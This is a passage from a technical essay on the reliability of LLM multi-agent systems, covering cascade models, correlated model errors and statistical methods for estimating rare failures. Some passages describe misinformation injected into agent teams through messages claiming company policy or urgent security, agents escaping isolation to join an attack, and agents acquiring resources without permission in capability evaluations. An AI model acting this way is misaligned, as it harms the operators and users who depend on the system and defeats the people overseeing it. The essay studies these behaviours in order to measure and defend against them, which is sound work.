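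An LLM agent might have random gains if it interprets the same orders differently from run to run. In most runs, a wholesaler may treat a surge in orders as a one-off and pass it on unchanged or smooth it out. In others, it may see the start of a trend and order far more than its customer did. If it faces the same choice every week, the gains multiply. Random gains would also explain why the spread of costs keeps growing late in the game, but so would a constant gain above 1 over time, or an agent that makes larger errors when it has an unusual amount of stock or backlog.

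None of the studies of LLM agents described so far has measured gains of this kind, so the contribution of these gains to rare failures is still a conjecture. Measuring them looks feasible. An experimenter could save the situation of one stage in the middle of a game, make a second version with 10 more cases in the stage's incoming order, and continue the game many times from each version. The differences in later orders would show how much the stage enlarges the same disturbance in different runs, provided there were enough runs to separate this effect from ordinary decision noise. Because stock, backlog and deliveries all carry a disturbance forward, the gain would be a matrix instead of a single number, a case that Kesten's theorem also covers.

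## How failures spread between agents

Agents can fail together through contagion, in which one agent's failure causes another's. Suppose a retailer agent orders 40 cases by mistake, and the wholesaler agent takes this as rising demand and orders 60. Agents can also fail together because they share a model, data source or instruction, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a shared prompt template gives the wrong delivery time, all four agents in a supply chain may order too much in the same week, even if none reacts to another's order.

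The guide *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) lists "cascading reliability failures" separately from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses. The two need different remedies, because cutting the links between agents stops a cascade but doesn't fix a shared weakness. Experimenters can also cut the links to tell the two apart, since failures that still coincide must have a common cause.

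Even a rare common cause can make a joint failure far more likely. Suppose each of four agents fails in 1% of weeks. If the failures are independent, all four fail in the same week once in 100 million weeks. If a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that hits all four, they all fail together about once in 1,000 weeks.

### The branching model

The simplest model of contagion is a branching process, which epidemiologists also use for the early stage of an outbreak. Its main quantity is the reproduction number R, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. The first failure causes R others on average, these cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of a cascade, including the first failure, is

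1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

which is 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99.

Most cascades are much smaller than the average. The table assumes that the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, as it does when many agents each have a small, independent chance of picking up the error.

| R | Average size | Cascades that stop at the first failure | Cascades of 100 or more failures |
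|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | fewer than 1 in a billion |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |
| 1 | infinite | 37% | 8% |

At R = 0.9, more than half of all cascades stop after one or two failures. The 1.7% that reach 100 failures account for about a third of all failures, so contagion can concentrate losses in a few runs even if every failure causes the same loss. At R = 1, cascade sizes follow a power law, and the chance of at least n failures is about 0.8/√n. This tail, with k = 0.5, is heavier than in any of the Pareto examples above. When R is above 1, some cascades stop only when they run out of agents. At R = 1.1, about 18% do.

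The model assumes an unlimited number of healthy agents. A four-agent supply chain can't have a hundred failed agents, but it could have a hundred bad orders, each causing the next.

### Thresholds and dense links

In a branching process, each failed neighbour has its own chance of causing an agent to fail, so an agent with more neighbours is at greater risk. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) instead describes agents that fail once a threshold fraction of their neighbours have failed. With a threshold of 0.18, one failed neighbour is enough to make an agent fail if it has five neighbours, but not if it has six.

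In a random network with this threshold, a single failure can set off a very large cascade only if agents have between 1 and about 6 neighbours on average. With fewer, the network splits into disconnected fragments, and with more, most agents have too many working neighbours for one failed neighbour to make them fail. Just below the upper limit, large cascades are extremely rare, but those that occur spread to almost the whole network. Such a system could pass a long series of tests and then collapse after a disturbance that looked no different from earlier ones.

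Which model fits LLM agents probably depends on how they read their messages. An agent that acts on any instruction it receives fits the branching model, while one that compares several reports before acting is closer to Watts's model. Comparing reports does not help if most of them repeat the same mistake, a danger that Reid and colleagues call conformity bias.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that dense links between banks absorb small shocks but transmit large ones. In an invented example, ten firms can each absorb a loss of 10, and one fails, leaving its partners with a loss of 75. If all nine others share the loss, each loses about 8 and survives. If the firms trade only within two groups of five, the failed firm's four partners lose about 19 each and fail. With a loss of 180, separate groups limit the damage. All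 nine partners lose 20 each and fail in the fully linked network, but if the groups are separate, the second group of five survives.

### Planting a false statement in a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in teams of three or four LLM agents and recorded which agents adopted it. They tested six software frameworks for building such teams. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. They counted an agent as adopting the statement if its output repeated or relied on the notice without rejecting it.

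In five frameworks every agent adopted the error, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. In chains, the error advanced one step at a time. In teams with a central manager, it spread quickly to the workers once the manager had adopted it, and in group chats it reached everyone within three messages. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error.

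These figures probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread. An agent is supposed to follow its instructions, and the other agents may have had no way of knowing that the notice was out of date. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted false claims as ordinary messages, the claims seldom reached the final output if they were plainly worded. The main exception was the MetaGPT framework, where 46.7% of runs on multi-step logic and calculation problems ended with the error. But when the message cited company policy or was presented as an urgent security fix, the error reached the final output in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

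The infection rate also depended on which agent had the error. In a LangGraph team, the rate was 100% when the error was in the manager and 9.7% when it was in a worker. For CrewAI, the rates were 100% and 15.9%.

The paper also proposes a condition for an error to grow at first:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that one agent's output leads another agent that reads it to adopt the error in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the error drops it. The spectral radius ρ(A) measures the strength of feedback through the links between agents. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another's output, 2 for a manager that exchanges messages with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain, because nothing returns to an earlier agent.

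The condition therefore can't hold in a one-way chain, however readily the agents pass errors on. Yet in a calibration experiment, a meaningless codeword reached about 92% of a five-agent chain, so an error can run from one end of a short chain to the other without any feedback. Xie and colleagues call their risk indicator a heuristic, not a "deployment guarantee".

### Filtering the messages between agents

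The same researchers built a filter that sits between the agents and breaks each message into single claims. It passes claims that follow from confirmed facts and blocks claims that contradict them. The fastest setting tags uncertain claims as uncertain and passes them on unchecked. The strictest setting checks all uncertain claims against a knowledge base with the help of another LLM, and the balanced setting checks only those from agents that summarise or decide for the team. If the filter finds a false claim, it sends the message back for rewriting and, after repeated failures, removes the claim.

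| Defence | Final output free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The averages cover three frameworks and three kinds of message, and some combinations did much worse. In LangGraph, the fastest setting kept only 58.3% of runs free of the error when the message cited company policy. When the message was a false security alert, all three settings kept 76.7% of runs free of it. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, and a firm's agents would encounter many claims that no such knowledge base covers.

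Two existing defences kept 76% and 79% of outputs free of the error, but only 16% and 11% of runs also produced something usable. A defence can stop errors from spreading by halting the work, so its success rate means little unless we also know how much work gets done.

The filter slows the spread of an error but does not stop it. In the fitted model for LangGraph, the strictest setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the share of agents with the error at the end of a run fell from 80% to 4%. But δ was zero to two decimal places, so β × ρ(A) was still larger than δ, and in this model the error would keep spreading slowly if the run continued. A longer run would therefore need a stronger filter for the same protection.

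### Chains in which errors shrink

Errors that agents make themselves do not always spread. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of two or three LLMs on questions about ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the earlier agents' answers. The researchers scored every answer for unsupported claims on a scale from 0 to 1, using reference facts and an LLM as judge.

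In the three-agent chains, the average score (lower is better) fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. Later agents corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. Most of the rest disappeared from the answers. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so some of the improvement in the score came from agents saying less.

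Part of the fall comes from the change of model. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3, which had the highest score for unsupported claims, always came first in these chains, and that LLaMA-3-70B, which had the lowest, always came third. In a separate test that varied the order, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.26 to 0.27 and chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 to 0.34. GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it answered alone, so seeing earlier answers seems to have reduced its unsupported claims by about a fifth.

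The information available to the next agent may explain why this differs from the planted errors. LLMs are trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis and can correct a wrong statement about it, but they have no independent information about where a firm keeps its data. An inflated order in a supply chain is more like the misplaced data source, because the wholesaler cannot see what customers are buying and so has little basis for deciding that the retailer has made a mistake.

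### Error amplification by architecture

How a team is organised might also determine how far errors spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and 260 configurations, with the same computing budget for each. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other directly.

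The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra computation coordination failures cause. They are not failure rates. The last column below gives each team's average failure rate divided by that of a single agent.

| Architecture | Reported amplification factor | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
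|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Independent teams failed only 18% more often. Errors spreading between agents can't explain the difference, because agents in these teams exchange no messages. In the paper's regression, the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance after controlling for other team features (p = 0.658).

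The extra links in hybrid teams seem to have caused more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these failures was 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a bound on the failure rate itself. If n agents each make an error in their own subtask with probability p, and any error that survives spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n × p. A team of four agents, each with a 5% error rate, fails 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often as one agent on one subtask. An orchestrator that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to 4.9%. The paper cites the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its theorem, but the teams in that study had at most nine agents, so under this bound the ratio between failure probabilities could not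 have exceeded nine.

The theorem assumes that errors are independent. If all four agents always erred together, the team would fail only 5% of the time, because the same errors would fall on fewer separate occasions. But shared errors cause harm when a firm relies on one agent to catch or make up for another's mistake.

### Evidence for common causes

Long before LLMs, software engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs separately from the same specification, and ran each on a million inputs. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently,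 and eight programs failed on two of those inputs.

Programs can fail together without copying from each other or sharing a flaw, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs never fail on 90% of inputs, and each independently fails half the time on the other 10%. Each fails on 5% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.25%. In fact, both fail on 2.5%.

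LLMs have more in common than those students' programs did, including much of their training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so using the best model from each company may not make their errors independent.

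Random picking underestimates how often independent models would choose the same wrong answer, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" always depends on how the analyst defines independence. If the baseline ignores question difficulty, models with no meaningful dependence may appear linked.

The same caution applies to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because they face the same outcomes. Some of the correlation therefore comes from hard questions. Some may also come from questions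 whose answers were in the training data.

For copies of the same model, the consequences can be large. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of one model. If n forecasters all have a correlation of c with one another, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

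independent ones. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.5. In the experiment, a simulated market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. For an operator who wants one agent to cover for another, it makes little difference whether they fail together because of shared training or because the question is hard.

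### What a bound on cascades requires

A guarantee needs an upper limit on R that holds under stress. Suppose each failure causes at most r further failures on average, whatever has already gone wrong, and r is below 1. The average cascade then has at most 1/(1 − r) failures, whichever agent fails first.

An R measured in normal operation averages over common errors and conditions, so it does not provide this limit. A wholesaler can absorb a late delivery when it has plenty of stock, but it passes the delay on when its shelves are empty. R might therefore be 0.5 while the chain has stock and 2 after a surge in demand has used it up.

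Some errors are more convincing than others. Suppose each agent's messages reach ten others, and a reader accepts a false statement 8% of the time. R appears to be 0.8, which suggests an average cascade of 5. But if the readers share a model, they may all accept the same 8% of false statements and all reject the rest. R is then 10 for the statements they accept, and each of those spreads through the entire system. The contrast between plainly worded messages and those that cite company policy suggests that LLM agents can behave this way.

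Even without such complications, R is hard to measure accurately enough to predict how large cascades will get. With 100 observed failures and the Poisson assumption used earlier, an estimate of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.71 to 1.09. The average cascade would have about 3.5 failures if R were 0.71, but a cascade could grow without limit if R were 1.09.

A valid limit on R does little to constrain the largest cascades if agents react alike. Suppose each agent has two readers, and in every round either all the readers of failed agents accept the error, with probability ¼, or none do. The average number of further failures per failure is 0.5 at every stage. Yet the cascade exceeds 100 failures whenever readers accept the error six rounds in a row, which has a probability of (¼)⁶, or 1 in 4,096. If the readers decided independently, the chance of a cascade that large would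 be less than one in a billion. A guarantee about rare disasters therefore has to limit the dependence between agents as well as their average behaviour.

Limits on links are easier to verify because the firm sets them. If no agent's output reaches more than k others and each accepts an error with probability at most p, then R is at most k × p. For a very convincing error, p may be close to 1, and then even one recipient per agent is nearly enough to sustain a cascade. Dividing the agents into groups with no channel between them gives a limit that does not depend on p. In groups of five, a failure in one agent can spread to at most four others. However, small groups lose a larger network's ability to absorb small shocks, and they may still fail together if they share a model.

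Limits on the links between agents also depend on barriers that prevent agents from opening new ones. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined one attack after exchanging messages, although their operator had meant to isolate them.

Finally, the system needs a safeguard that can stop a cascade and does not fail for the same reasons as the agents. Another LLM is a doubtful choice. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that LLM judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. A fixed limit on order size, or a person with separate information, is less likely to fail when the agents do.

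A safeguard must be able to act on the errors it detects. When Xie and colleagues let their filter check claims but not block them or send them back, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, hardly more than the 2.2% with no defence. The safeguard must also act quickly, because failures can multiply. If the spread starts with one failure and each new failure causes two more in the next round, stopping it after five rounds leaves a total of 63 failures, compared with 2,047 after ten.

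## Estimating failures too rare to observe

If disastrous runs are rare, most tests will contain none, and a tester has to work out how much a clean record proves. Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% for some value of p, the tester can exclude the value with 95% confidence. The largest value she cannot exclude is

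p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. Thirty clean runs therefore exclude only failure rates above 9.5%. To exclude rates above 1 in 1,000, the rate of the invented System B, she needs 2,995 clean runs, and for 1 in 10,000 she needs about 30,000. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in which the unwanted behaviour never appeared in 2,800 runs. That record is compatible with one failure in every 935 runs.

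A good system can fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 target, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 runs to support the same claim, and the tester has to choose that rule before seeing the results.

### Repeated runs of the same few cases

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and drawn from the conditions the system will face. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that reads a web page from the European Chemicals Agency and lists a substance's hazard statements. With GPT-5 mini as its model, the agent made no mistakes in 70 runs, ten on each of seven substances with several hazard statements. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 4.2% if all 70 runs count as independent, but 35% if each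 substance counts only once. The paper also reports a Bayesian analysis that includes two simpler substances. The upper end of its range for the failure probability rises from 3.6% to 33.5% when the analysis counts substances instead of runs.

In a supply chain, likewise, thirty thousand replays of one demand path would give a precise failure rate for that path but very little information about others.

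A reliability claim also needs a definition of failure and a description of the operating conditions, as Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They add that evidence may no longer apply after a firm changes the model, a prompt or a tool. If a provider updates its model every month, the firm may have to start collecting evidence again each time.

### Targets in safety-critical industries

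Some industries set failure targets per hour of operation, such as aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Others set them per demand, meaning each time a system has to act. The international standard IEC 61508 uses both units to define four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For a function that seldom has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 4 means an average probability of dangerous failure between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per demand. For a function that operates continuously, it means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, which is the lower end of the per-demand range.

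The table shows how much testing without a failure would be needed to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above each target. For each SIL, the target is the highest failure rate in its range.

| Target | Highest permitted rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, per demand | 1 in 10 | 29 demands |
| SIL 4, per demand | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 demands |
| SIL 4, continuous | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours, or 34,000 years |
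| Aviation | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

Thirty runs without a failure would barely support SIL 1, the weakest level. If each decision counts as a demand, an agent that runs continuously and makes 60 decisions an hour would fail about once a week even at the SIL 4 limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

### The classic argument against relying on tests

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets the low failure rates aviation requires. Running many copies in parallel shortens the test, but even 10,000 copies running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate three billion hours of testing. Engineers also cannot avoid the problem by combining several less reliable programs, because their calculation would assume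 that the programs fail independently. Testing that assumption would require measuring joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures in question.

Littlewood and Strigini made a Bayesian version of the argument in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone starts with a prior that gives every possible failure rate equal weight, then sees a program run for t hours without failing. For her, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is only one half. Anyone who wants high confidence for a much longer period must already have had good reason to expect a low failure rate, for example from the program's design or a mathematical proof.

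Simulated agents are much cheaper to test than aircraft. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per decision, 30,000 Beer Games with 100 decisions each would cost $3,000. Excluding a failure rate above one in a million would cost $300,000, and excluding a rate above one in a billion would cost $300 million. The classic argument is therefore much weaker for moderate targets, provided that the simulation resembles the real operation. It still applies to a firm that wants aviation-grade reliability or can only test on real orders.

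### Limits on losses without assumptions about their distribution

The zero-failure bound also limits the size of losses. If a failure is defined as any loss above the largest one in the sample, the sample contains no failures. With 95% confidence, at most 9.5% of all future runs will then exceed the largest loss in 30 runs. This bound holds for any loss distribution. In the 25-week games, GPT-5 mini's highest cost was 8,644, so at least 90.5% of its runs under the same conditions should cost no more than that. A tester needs 299 runs to get such a limit for the 99% quantile.

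No comparable limit exists for CVaR (the average loss in the worst given fraction of runs) unless the maximum possible loss is known. Up to 9.5% of runs may have losses above 8,644, and the data don't show how far above. If those losses could be arbitrarily large, the average loss in the worst 10% of runs could be too.

Suppose a contract caps the cost of a run at 100,000. In the worst case compatible with the bound, 9.5% of runs reach the cap and the rest cost 8,644. The average of the worst 10% is then

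(9.5% × 100,000 + 0.5% × 8,644) / 10% ≈ 95,500

which is so close to the cap that the 30 runs have contributed almost nothing. If 3,000 runs had all stayed at or below 8,644, the limit would fall to about 9,600.

A tester can use the other ordered losses as well as the largest. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band of constant width around the whole observed distribution. With 30,000 runs, the band still allows an error of 0.7 percentage points, which is far too much for estimating the worst 0.1%. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) limits quantiles and CVaR using bounds on the ordered losses that can be tighter in the tail. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies related methods to harmful LLM outputs. A harm score on a fixed scale has a known maximum, but the cost of a supply chain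 has one only if something limits how much the agents can order or owe.

### Extrapolating from the worst observed cases

To estimate failures beyond the data without many more runs, the tester has to assume something about them. Extreme value theory supplies one such assumption. For most common distributions, losses above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

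P(L > u + y | L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. A Pareto tail with exponent k has ξ = 1/k, and as ξ approaches zero the tail becomes exponential.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs cost more than 10,000, and the best fit to those 100 is β = 2,000 and ξ = 0.25. The fit implies that one run in a million costs more than 82,000. But with 100 data points the standard error of ξ is about 0.125, so any value from 0 to 0.5 is plausible. With β fixed, the one-in-a-million cost is 28,000 if ξ is 0 and 406,000 if ξ is 0.5. The method also assumes that the worst failures follow the same tail distribution as the moderately bad ones. If the sample contained only runs that cost 90, the method would not predict System B's failures.

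*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured risk even when no failure occurred. The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and calculated the probability, p, that a model would answer each query with a specific harmful statement. They could measure p even when it was tiny because the model computes a probability for every token. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the ten highest scores in a small test set against the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. They then fitted a straight line to these points and extended it to forecast risk in a larger set.

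Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if the straight-line trend continues, it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a failure probability of 1%, and the worst in 100,000 would have a failure probability of 10%.

The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. Still, the better method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% missed by at least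 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues note that forecasts based on ten values are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. They drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and forecast only for sets up to a few thousand times larger than the test. For a supply chain, a tester would need a similar measure of how close each uneventful run came to disaster.

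### Making failures more frequent

Importance sampling changes the system so that it fails often, then corrects for the change. The tester samples runs from the modified system and gives each failing run y the weight p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the run's probability in the real system and q(y) is its probability in the modified one. The total weight divided by the number of runs is an unbiased estimate of the real failure probability, as long as the modified system can produce every failure that the real one can.

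Suppose a disaster requires three bad decisions in a row, each with a probability of 1%, so it happens once in a million runs. The tester modifies the agent to make each bad decision with a probability of 50%. Now one run in eight ends in disaster, and the tester weights each one by (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. The estimate is ⅛ × 8 in a million, which equals the true probability of 1 in a million. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 8% of the estimate.

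Now suppose a second path to disaster has a real probability of 4 in a million, but the modified agent takes it only once in a billion runs. The true risk is then 5 in a million. A thousand modified runs will almost certainly miss the second path, and the tester will report 1 in a million with the same reassuring standard error. If she did sample it, that run would have a weight of 4,000 and her estimate would be 4, which is impossible for a probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and warn that the weights in a sample cannot reveal failure paths the sample has missed.

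Their own method adjusts the LLM's weights to make an event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tested it with two small models on more than 300 events, mostly the appearance of a particular token in a text of up to 50 tokens. For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. Plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ runs to measure a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10%. The estimates could still be far off. For GPT-2 Small and events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of estimates based on 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

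Agents write much longer texts, and the weight of a run is a product over all its tokens. Suppose the modification changes the logarithm of each token's probability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 1,000 weighted runs are worth about 600 ordinary ones if each run has 50 tokens, but only about 7 if each has 500. Someone testing a supply-chain agent would therefore do better to alter the probabilities of only the few tokens that state the order. But if the agent decides on a wild order while reasoning, changing only those tokens would miss the harmful choice.

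Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the training that made a failure rare. Their method compares a model before and after safety training and exaggerates the difference in the opposite direction:

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − constant

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the original, and higher values give models that fail more often. In one example, the trained model is supposed to write code that compares passwords without leaking information through timing. The model at α = 4.5 wrote an insecure version in 124 of 1,024 answers. The token probabilities of these failures show how fast the failure rate changes with α, and extending that trend in a straight line back to α = −1 gives an estimate of the trained model's failure rate.

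Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method worked for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with at most about 1,000 labelled answers, whereas direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. The straight line is an observed pattern that need not always hold. The method also needs the full token probabilities from both versions of the model, which a firm that rents a model through an online service will rarely have.

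*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead steers a model's internal activations towards harmful answers. It checks estimates from 500 weighted samples against 10,000 ordinary ones, so the comparison covers outcomes much more common than the events in Yang and colleagues' tests.

### Restarting runs from dangerous states

Multilevel splitting leaves the agents unchanged and starts extra runs from situations that have already become dangerous. The tester chooses a measure of danger, such as the total backlog in the chain, and a series of rising levels. The probability of disaster is the chance of reaching the first level, times the chance of reaching the second from the first, and so on.

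If a disaster has a probability of one in a million, the tester can divide the path to it into six levels, each with a one in ten chance of being reached from the level before. The sixth level is the disaster itself. She starts 1,000 runs, of which about 100 reach the first level. She saves each one's state when it reaches that level and starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states. About 100 of these reach the second level, and she repeats the procedure up to the sixth. Her estimate of the disaster's probability is the product of the six observed fractions, which is close to 0.1⁶.

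If the runs are independent, each fraction has a relative variance of 0.9/100, so the product has a relative standard error of about √(6 × 0.009), or 23%. This takes 6,000 runs, most of them shorter than a full game. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. In practice the error is larger, because many of the later runs descend from the same few saved states.

Splitting works well if disasters build up gradually. But if they typically come from sudden mistakes, such as an agent adding a zero to an order in an otherwise normal week, the intermediate levels do not help, because runs with a high backlog are no closer to that mistake. If half of all disasters came from slow growth and half from sudden mistakes, the estimate would still be right on average over many repetitions, but nearly every one would find only the slow half. Heavy-tailed losses often come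 from one big jump, so they may be the hardest for splitting to estimate.

A saved state must include everything that affects the rest of the run. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies splitting to communication networks, stores the complete state of the simulator at each level. For a chain of LLM agents, the saved state would include stocks, backlogs and shipments, as well as any notes and conversation history the agents can read. The restarted agents must also sample their answers at random, because at temperature zero most copies would repeat the original run.

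LLM agents can be restarted from intermediate states. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, rebuilt such states from 107 failed runs of two coding agents and restarted the agents from them to measure the chance of success at each step. They also asked LLM judges to mark the step where each run went wrong. For 66% of these labels, the chance of success did not fall at the marked step. An LLM's opinion of how badly a run is going may therefore be a poor measure of danger to use in splitting.

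*SCARCE* (2026) learns its measure of danger from data, using the internal states of a safety model to estimate how often an LLM violates a policy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the internal activations of very small language models, for events with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. Splitting was often more accurate than the best competing method when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the competing method could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that a firm worried about a disaster may reasonably prefer.

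These experiments concern single answers, small models, policy violations or communication networks. Estimating the chance of a ruinous run in a chain of agents would require a simulator that can save its state, a good measure of danger, and a check against plain sampling where failures are still common enough to observe.

### Combining clean tests of separate steps

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities already test agents from prepared states. They divide a harmful task, such as acquiring resources without permission, into milestones and start the agent several times at each. In these tests, the dangerous outcome is the agent's success. In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini models made ten attempts at each of four milestones of one task and failed every time.

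Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how far 40 failures in 40 attempts limit the chance of success for an agent that keeps trying. If the agent had an 8.8% chance of passing each of four milestones, it would fail all 40 attempts only 2.5% of the time. Assuming the chance is the same at every milestone, values above 8.8% can therefore be excluded with 97.5% confidence. At 8.8% per milestone, the chance of passing all four in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000.

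The number of safe attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record is enough to show that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the record supports the same bound for only 10 attempts. Similarly, a supply chain that recovers fully after each bad order is much safer than one in which the damage accumulates, even if individual decisions are equally reliable in both.

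The calculation requires that the agent's chance of passing each milestone never exceeds the tested value, whatever has happened before. Separate tests that each start fresh from a prepared state can't establish this. Suppose the agent finds an approach that works at every milestone in one of every eleven attempts at the whole task. The tests would show a success rate of about 9% at each milestone, but the agent would pass all four in a row about 9% of the time instead of 0.006%.

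## What a stability guarantee must state and assume

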